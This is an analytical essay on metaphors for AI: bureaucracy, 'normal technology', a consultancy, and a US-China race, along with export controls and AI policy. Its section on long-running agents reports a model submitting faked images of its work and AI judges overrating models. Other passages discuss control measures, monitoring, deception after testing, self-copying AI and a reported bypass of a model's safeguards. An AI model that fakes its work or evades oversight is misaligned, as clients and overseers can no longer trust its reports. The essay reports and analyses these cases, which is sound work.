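Many farmers felt that the grain elevator owners were robbing them, but the system looked technical and they struggled to explain what was wrong with it. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble with AI. Statistical models do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, sometimes without any warning. Suppose a fisherman who earns his year's income in six weeks applies for a benefit. An official who has never met such a case can use it to rethink what the rule is for, but a model applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with great confidence. The fisherman may know that something went wrong without being able to say what. The benefits office may not know either, because nobody fully understands how a language model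 simplifies its inputs.

AI could still be very dangerous if it resembles a bureaucracy, because bureaucracies can cause catastrophes without superintelligence. Farrell and Shalizi recall that in Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved.

### A technology like electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the same institute. They object to treating AI as "a separate species", the comparison Ngo uses. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still change society as much as electricity did.

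"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. A new method affects people only after somebody has turned it into a product, customers have learned to use it, and organisations have changed to take advantage of it. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

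Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting cases that doctors had already noticed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people overestimate how quickly AI is spreading. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that almost a year after the first "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. These figures predate the long-running agents of 2026, so they don't show how fast those agents are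 spreading.

Ngo's species argument starts from intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people get mostly from technology. Humans today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate. They think the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who have AI to help them, and they expect AI alone to do clearly better in few real tasks. They predict, for example, that it will not meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to tests in which people donate small sums to charity, since people often do that willingly, so an AI that was very good at raising money would not refute their prediction about persuasion.

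Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to keep AI under control, mostly with familiar methods. If a person had to approve every action, either the benefit of automation would disappear or the person would start to approve actions without checking them. But companies can audit a system, monitor it, install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong, and give it only the access it needs. An agent that checks invoices, for instance, might be able to read bank statements but not make payments. Narayanan and Kapoor think a growing share of jobs will consist of this kind of supervision.

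They also expect the market to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had the best safety record and came out ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was heading for closure. They admit that social media went differently, since harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act.

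### The ordinary view's order of risks

Their ranking of risks is close to the reverse of Amodei's. They put inequality, concentrated power, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press first because, they argue, people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests, as they have with earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by AI that acts against the intentions of its makers or users, by far the most speculative risk. By "speculative" they mean that the risk may not exist at all, and that more research could settle whether it does. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course or not, and more measurements could show which. More measurements are unlikely to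 settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years. If research could settle whether misalignment is a real risk, that is a good reason to fund the research, as Narayanan and Kapoor support. It is a weak reason to give the risk low priority, because astronomers were right to keep watching YR4 until they had their measurements.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that people won't trust an AI system with important tasks until it has done well on unimportant ones. On this view, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted some quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. The argument is weaker for AI that behaves well during testing and misbehaves later. They treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect progress in AI to make it easier to detect.

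The two rankings lead to conflicting policies. Someone who fears uncontrollable AI will want only a few closely watched companies to have it. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring licences to build powerful models and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such rules would concentrate the market and leave many products dependent on the same model, so one flaw would affect them all. They prefer *resilience*, or preparing society to absorb shocks. They would promote competition, improve incident reporting, and strengthen defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and checks on people who order biological materials. They also want governments to compensate people who lose from automation and to consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

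They concede that open models would make things worse if AI turned out to be uncontrollable, and recommend going ahead cautiously for now. They leave military AI out of the essay because it needs separate study, so a security adviser would find nothing there about one of the dangers most relevant to the job.

Readers have disagreed about the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how the word can describe the advanced systems in the essay, which seem close to human in general ability. A review on the law review site Jotwell praises the label and predicts that it will produce "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor have since written that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular because people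 would like it to be true. That may be so, but the reasons for its popularity have no bearing on whether AI will take decades to spread.

### AI as a management consultancy

In a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, the writer Ted Chiang compared AI to the management consultancy McKinsey, which, unlike a market or a power grid, has obvious people in charge. Executives who want to cut jobs can hire consultants who recommend the cuts, then tell staff that they are following expert advice. Chiang argued that companies can use AI in the same way, by following the recommendations of an algorithm that they commissioned themselves. His main concern was that AI would help owners increase their profits at the expense of workers while nobody took the blame.

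Comparing AI to a consultancy also treats it as an actor, because a consultancy is a firm. But a consultancy has clients, so readers wonder who hired it and why. Their attention shifts to employers and shareholders, and the main danger becomes the effect of somebody's choice about who gains and who loses.

*Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one common understanding of company law, in which directors should run a company for its shareholders' profit. On that view, a board may decide that one-off redundancy payments are worth making for savings that seem permanent. For workers who keep their jobs, *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, reports that AI-based management puts a screen between them and their managers. For example, a delivery driver may have nobody to complain to when an app cuts his pay.

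Some companies seem to use AI as an excuse for layoffs without using much AI. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives attribute job cuts to AI and investors often push up the share price in response. Sam Altman of OpenAI has acknowledged that technology executives use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway.

Chiang's comparison of AI to McKinsey fits less well when the client isn't an employer. Few trade unions or tenants' groups could afford McKinsey, but they can use a chatbot to read a contract. Chiang also wondered whether AI could be made to help workers instead of management. The comparison assumes that AI does what the client wants, so it doesn't address systems that do something nobody asked for.

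### Putting the company back in the sentence

Chiang, Farrell and Narayanan all object that when people write about AI as the actor, readers can lose sight of the company that built, sold or deployed it. In Amodei's scenario, the country of geniuses materialises, although a company like his would have had to build it. *We the Doomers*, an essay on agency in AI, similarly argues that an AI system's goals always come from outside it. In a company, for example, a product manager turns what the business wants into a goal for the software.

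For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, says the model "keeps itself honest on long runs by building controls" and flags results it can't reproduce. With the company as subject, the sentence might read: "Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 to build controls and flag results that don't reproduce, and sells it for jobs that last days." The facts are much the same, but the second version leads readers to ask Anthropic how often the model misses a false result, and who pays if one ends up in the design of a bridge. Anthropic does write "we" when it describes how it tests its models, but where the page describes the model's work, the model is mostly the subject.

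Talk about AI can obscure the decisions of officials as well as those of companies. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This is one anecdote, and Farrell and Shalizi accept that the cuts had many causes, but it shows how a forecast about AI can make a political decision sound inevitable.

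Farrell and colleagues go further and claim that talk of superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from real problems, much as Carvalho claimed that fear of superintelligence had overshadowed economic risks. They don't measure anyone's attention or test whether readers blame a company less when the AI is the subject of the sentence. A court would look at contracts and negligence however a journalist had described the case. The remedy is also odd, because a company is itself a large organisation that people talk about as if it were a person, which is the habit Farrell and colleagues complain about, though a government can fine a company, unlike an AI system.

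### Agents that work for days

The rewritten sentence about Fable 5.2 also leaves out how much the model may do unsupervised. Anthropic finished the training before the job began, and during a run that lasts days, neither Anthropic nor the customer may have anyone watching. According to Anthropic, the model can take loosely defined engineering work and coordinate hundreds of subagents (other AI agents that each do part of the job), or even more than a thousand. Such work is much closer to acting on a changing world than anything Farrell and colleagues described in March 2025.

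The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid work an AI agent can complete from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. It contains 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

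In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. On 240 projects, that would be a rise from 6 successes to about 99 in 13 months.

A more favourable test setup explains part of the rise. By July, the testers had added a second agent that played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and they allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models. Fable 5.2 is also well ahead of its competitors, with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scoring about 21% in the same table. It still fails on most projects, which fits the finding by Hong (2026) at Epoch AI that no model met the organisation's standard for employees.

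The index partly addresses a complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor made about older tests. They wrote that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that this revealed little about whether it could practise law, because exams reward what is easy to mark. The index uses freelance projects, which are complete jobs with a client's instructions and files. It doesn't test their prediction of slow diffusion, since it measures what agents can do and not how many clients hire them.

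What agents do while they work is a bigger problem for the institutional comparisons. On one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the file and checking the geometry. Saying "OpenAI submitted faked images" would be misleading, since presumably nobody at OpenAI knew about the project. An accurate sentence needs both the company and the model, as in "OpenAI built and sold a model that faked its work."

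Human judges can still catch such fakes, but few customers could afford to have people check everything that a thousand agents produce over several days. Narayanan and Kapoor are counting partly on AI to detect deception by other AI, but when the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in place of human ones, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half.

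Of the institutional comparisons, bureaucracy best prepares readers for AI that fakes its work, because officials cheat too. Farrell and Shalizi describe how the Chinese leadership judged provincial officials by GDP growth, and the officials learned to doctor the figures. The comparison is limited, because an official has a career to lose and works at human speed, and governments have had centuries to learn how officials cheat. Comparing AI to a library, a price or a power grid gives readers no reason to look for faked work, or for a system that copies itself to another computer. Narayanan and Kapoor considered AI that escapes and copies itself and ranked the danger low, but a reader who remembered only the comparison with electricity might never consider it.

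This evidence supports the worry that an unmonitored agent will choose bad means to a goal somebody gave it. Employers have as much reason to worry about that as security advisers do. The evidence doesn't show that agents have aims of their own, since a client set the goal of every project in the index, as *We the Doomers* would predict.

### The critics on agents since 2025

In a 2026 essay that cites sources up to May of that year, Farrell and Shalizi still reject the idea that large models are becoming agents with motives of their own. They argue that language models do not optimise anything when they run, and they cite research by Hägele and colleagues that found models become more of a "hot mess" the longer they reason. This is reassuring about a coherent plot to seize power, but less so about accidents, because a thousand confused agents with access to a company's systems could do a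 great deal of damage.

They also argue that even much better AI could not replace a bureaucracy, because officials have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. The Work Projects Administration, an American public works agency of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and there was no correct answer for a machine to find. A government that gave such choices to AI would still be making a political decision, and the people who lost out would have a harder time finding someone to complain to.

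Narayanan and Kapoor have paid more attention to agents. In their 2025 guide, they planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a field. In February, the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported on a paper they wrote with others, which proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten is fairly accurate, but a traveller who can't tell which booking is wrong still has to check all ten.

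The guide also says that keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that if it is, they expect to be wrong "wholesale". They think the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, the process that Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow.

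## AI as a contest between rival powers

Any plan to slow AI down meets the objection that China might not slow down too. David Sacks made a version of this objection in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the same day that China's DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him in its history of how the idea of an AI race with China reached the American government.

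In this frame, the United States and China compete for AI as a prize or a weapon, and the main danger is coming second. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

Describing AI development as a race between countries treats AI as a technology with no aims of its own. The security adviser in Amodei's scenario asks what the country of geniuses wants, whereas an official who thinks in terms of a race asks which government will have the technology first, and by how many months. AI that escaped human control would harm both countries, but the race comparison leaves out outcomes in which both sides lose. Job losses also look different when the concern is which country is ahead. If American AI replaces an accountant in Ohio, the accountant is worse off, but the United States has become more productive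 and moved ahead in the race.

Some writers use both pictures at once. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep the best chips from their rivals. Authoritarian governments could become democratic and share the benefits, or face a stronger military. In this strategy, the country of geniuses is an ally that the democracies must recruit before their rivals do. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Lindsay (2025) quotes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, defence officials worry that some AIs might "go rogue", but they keep building because they are more worried that they will otherwise "catastrophically lose to China".

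Officials in Washington often ask Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who is winning the race. Their answer, "artificial intelligence is winning", treats AI as a third competitor.

### Who declares the threat, and to whom

In 1998, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of *securitisation*, in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. They treated it as a speech act, in which saying the words does something, "like betting, giving a promise, naming a ship" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*). A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, cited in Stritzel (2007), adds that a political community must come to believe that something it values is in mortal danger.

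*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains that a speaker who declares an issue a security threat has only made a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts the claim and tolerates an extraordinary response. Its examples of successful securitisation include visa limits on Chinese AI researchers.

Alexandr Wang made such a move the day after he attended Trump's inauguration. Wang ran Scale AI, which had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and he bought a full page in The Washington Post to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". A code below the headline led to a letter in which he presented falling behind as the threat and a five-point plan as the remedy. The move's success depended on the president and, to some extent, on the newspaper's other readers.

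Under the theory, a government can securitize a real threat as well as a false one. Lindsay uses "securitization" more narrowly, for exaggeration by people who profit from it.

The American public seems to accept that the rivalry matters. RAND, a policy research organisation, surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 for *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 37% gave it a 10. The same share, 72%, rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were hardly more worried about China, so RAND concluded that the worry comes from wider attitudes to China. Respondents did not have to say what they would give up to stay ahead, so the survey is poor evidence that the public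 would accept exceptional measures. Someone who chose 10 could still want the government to punish companies for biased hiring software.

### From a Chinese plan to American export controls

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the nation that led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned of the risks of both such language and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. It also looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the talk of a race had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its goal. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Paul Scharre similarly argued that describing AI development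 as an arms race misrepresents its risks and adds new ones.

American companies had already used the story to argue against regulation. In 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's failure to protect privacy after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of users. He told them that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, which made stricter privacy rules sound like a risk to the country.

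Defence contractors cited the rivalry when asking for money. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced that companies would need licences to send China advanced chips, parts for supercomputers and chipmaking tools. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories above certain technical thresholds would face a "presumption of denial". Americans would also need a licence to help such factories make chips, a kind of restriction that governments rarely place on their citizens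 in peacetime.

The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, gave reasons that did not depend on a race. It said China used these chips to build weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. Six days later, though, its officials told a public briefing that the new approach was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The phrase came from a speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. A lead implies a race, so by then the official explanation included that frame alongside an older concern about military technology.

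### Checking Transformer's account

Transformer argues that companies, investors and foundations created the story of an AI race and used it to win contracts, looser regulation and export controls. It wrongly says that the 2022 controls covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which the Bureau's announcement doesn't mention. It also says that fear of a rival reaching artificial general intelligence first partly drove the controls, which the announcement doesn't mention either. For this claim about motive, Transformer relies on a WIRED report about the links between the officials who designed the controls, so the claim is plausible but hard to check.

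Its account of lobbying is better supported. OpenAI's comments on the government's AI plan mention China more than 30 times and use it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) separately quotes OpenAI's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google's claim that policy decisions will decide a global competition.

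The most contested claim is that China is not in the race Americans describe. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention general AI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government hasn't tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state programme would have to do. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

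*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) present the same argument, but both quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for it. He wrote the 2017 warning with Cave and is a co-author of the unpublished paper behind Transformer's article, so all three sources largely depend on one person. China clearly competes in AI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China investment programme of 1 trillion yuan. The evidence that China is sprinting towards superintelligence is weak, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that it may feel compelled to start racing if the race story takes hold.

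Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded two of the research organisations whose influence the article describes, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. This may be a reason to read its account of those groups carefully, although the article names them and criticises the thinking they encouraged.

### One race, two policies on chips

Under Biden, some officials thought the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would dominate permanently, so the United States should slow China down, and advanced chips were the easiest thing to withhold. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that such AI is near. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so American companies should sell as much as they can, and Chinese AI that runs on American chips is better than Chinese AI that runs on Chinese ones.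 The U.S. Department of Commerce let companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, saying the sales would "promote continued American AI dominance".

The word "race" fits different policies because it doesn't specify what countries are competing for. If AI is like a bomb, a country should keep it from its rivals, but if it is like electricity, the country that sells the most equipment may do best. The choice of policy depends on this more specific comparison, which speakers seldom state. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has too many uses to count as a weapon, though they think military AI could produce one.

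Companies tend to favor the view of the contest that suits their business, though they may be sincere. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter export controls.

The controls have had mixed results. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to sell in China under the rules, and made up for the weaker hardware with more efficient software. Uncertain access to American models may also have made open Chinese models more attractive, because users can run them on their own computers.

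### What the Action Plan treats as a burden

The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), known as the AI Action Plan, begins: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." It compares the effort to the space race, and in its epigraph Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. Many of the plan's measures remove existing rules, whereas securitisation theory would predict new emergency powers. The plan does also include export controls and secure data centres for the military.

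The plan directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to review every investigation it began under Biden for theories that would "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC is also to review its past orders and settlements and try to change or cancel any that impose such a burden. Federal agencies are to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI funding, and to limit the money if those laws might make it less effective. Under the plan, however, the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The standards agency NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk.

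The plan has 30 policy headings under its three pillars. About seven concern safety or security, including research on controlling AI, defences against biological attack and plans for responding to incidents. Two concern workers, and none mentions consumer protection, discrimination or the division of AI's profits.

However, the plan also calls itself "worker-first", offers training, and sets up a research hub to study AI's effects on jobs. Its introduction says that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it, although the hub would have to investigate that question. Training and statistics may help people adjust to how employers use AI, but they don't limit that use.

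### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference, which suggests he had a security audience in mind. The table draws on the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle's (2025) letter to a parliamentary committee, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

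| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Announced | 14 February 2025 | 3 June 2025 |
| Risks named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, hidden flaws in adversaries' AI |
| What it turns away from | Bias and freedom of speech | "Censorship and regulations" |
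| Work announced | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Assessing rivals' AI, resisting "burdensome" foreign rules, securing "US dominance" of standards |
| AI that acts against people's wishes | Kept as a concern in Kyle's letter | Not mentioned |

According to the British announcement, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", yet Kyle was quoted in it as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true if the institute had done little on bias before. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the government had earlier promised to tackle a range of such harms through its own institute. He was unsure whether the government still had a plan to do so.

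Kyle partly answered in a letter ten days later. He wrote that his department would deal with bias through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. The government had moved bias to another office, but supporting new solutions to discrimination is different from having a team of government scientists test the most advanced models for it.

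Kyle's letter and the British announcement refer to criminals, hostile users of AI, and public confidence, which Kyle wanted so that people would adopt AI and the economy would grow. Neither mentions China. Britain prioritized security over bias without publicly appealing to an AI race.

The American statement uses the language of competition, but in it Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", an objection that a critic of securitisation could make. His new center still tests models for threats to national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, a standard that cyberattacks meet more easily than dangers nobody has yet seen, such as a model that escapes control. The center stayed inside NIST and continued to rely on voluntary agreements with companies.

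### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the same administration restricted the leading American models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 12 June that Lutnick had written to Anthropic placing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls. Foreigners could no longer use either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cited a US official who confirmed the letter. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

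An official told Axios that the government acted because another company said it had found a way around Mythos's safeguards. The government wanted time to strengthen its defences, and had already asked Anthropic to delay the release. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but Just Security described the breadth of this one as unprecedented. It also noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February.

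Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government had relaxed the controls by 30 June. They had lasted 18 days.

The race frame doesn't explain this exceptional measure well, because a government that feared coming second would hesitate to switch off its country's best models. Securitisation theory doesn't fit neatly either, because it describes a speaker persuading an audience, and Lutnick sent an unpublished letter to one company. An ordinary security worry about misuse, possibly mixed with a grudge, explains the episode better. Earlier the same month, Trump had signed an order that made government testing of new models voluntary, and Sacks had made sure that it did not create a licensing system. One reported security flaw still led to a licence requirement.

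### Protections as the price of losing

Critics think framing AI as a race makes every protection look like a handicap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that it turns choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, complains that people who used to ask for responsible oversight now hear reasons to abandon safeguards. Holland Michel (2023) raised the same worry earlier in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, which lists the "race" among several poorly supported assumptions that could lead to policies that harm particular groups.

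An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A rule against biased hiring software prevents 10 units of harm a year and raises the chance that the United States comes second by 1 in 10,000. If coming second would do 10,000 units of harm, the rule's expected harm is 1 unit, and it is worth keeping. If someone says that the nation's survival is at stake and puts the harm at 10 million units, the rule's expected harm rises to 1,000 units, and it is no longer worth keeping. When the stakes are that large, even a tiny slowdown in AI is enough to rule it out. Ngo's warning about tiny probabilities applies here too.

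The argument is weakest in assuming that a rule raises the chance of losing the race by even 1 in 10,000. A law about hiring software may not delay the training of a frontier model by a day, in which case it doesn't make losing more likely, however terrible losing would be. A long safety test before release could cause a delay. Defenders of the race frame should therefore estimate the effect of each rule, but they rarely do. They also tend to assume that Chinese companies face no such rules. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese system in which AI policy is closely tied to social stability and control of information, which also burdens companies.

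Lindsay adds that visions of superintelligence distract military planners from duller problems, such as officers who trust automated systems too much and governments that start wars because they overestimate their AI. He also puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041 at about zero. AI's progress in mathematics since he wrote makes that estimate look rash, but his warning about officers doesn't depend on it, because they can put too much trust in a system whether it is weak or strong.

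Defenders of the race framing have a serious case. The Hill found that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it, though the first observer it quoted was from Wedbush Securities, an investment firm. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* welcomed the plan. China had set a goal of leading the world in AI, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2022 that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces and monitor its citizens. The case does not depend on a race to superintelligence. A country could gain a military or commercial advantage by spreading ordinary AI through its factories and army faster than its rivals, and if a government that practises mass surveillance set the world's technical standards, civil rights might suffer in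 many countries.

That is a good argument for competing with China. It supports research spending, and perhaps chip controls, more than it supports cancelling a settlement with an American company that misled its customers. Some companies exploit the rivalry, but critics would be wrong to conclude from this that it is invented.

Race talk may also make the rivalry worse. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge collection said the frame can become self-fulfilling. At a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's opening line had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. By the time Transformer's article appeared, the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI. Countries with no frontier developer mostly have little part in this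 contest, though they stand to lose tax revenue whoever wins.

### Language as cause, excuse or sales pitch

In all these cases, policy changed at about the same time as people talked of survival or dominance. Several other explanations would produce the same pattern, so the timing alone doesn't show that the talk changed the policy.

Officials may already have wanted these policies for reasons unrelated to China. Removing references to diversity and climate change from a NIST guide doesn't speed up model training, and many Republicans opposed both kinds of language in documents that had nothing to do with China. A party that dislikes regulation would probably have cut AI rules even without competition from DeepSeek. Money is another possible cause. The political fund Leading the Future, launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen's investment firm, raised over $100 million to support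 candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that help China take the lead. If one of those candidates later votes against a safety law, the vote could reflect the donation, the argument about China, or a belief the candidate already held.

Governments can also use the same language while adopting different policies. Biden's and Trump's advisers both wanted to win but disagreed over whether to sell chips. Guo and Zhang compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025 and found that each government talked about AI safety but fitted it into its existing habits. The EU treated AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the country's infrastructure. Existing institutions seem to shape much of the response after someone declares a threat.

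A campaign's success does not show which of its arguments worked. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he said he did so because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

Case histories also over-represent successful appeals to the idea of a race. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". A historian estimating how much effect such language can have would also need to count failed appeals like this one, most of which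 happened in private meetings.

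## Whether metaphors change people's judgements

Unlike case histories, experiments can separate the effect of a comparison from the motives of the people who chose it, because researchers randomly assign readers to different versions. If two large groups read the same text with different metaphors and then favour different policies, the metaphor is the likely reason. The best-known experiment of this kind is about crime, and researchers have disagreed about it for years.

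### A beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood. The others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both groups saw the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 a year to more than 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

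Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (jobs, schools, finding the root causes). Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

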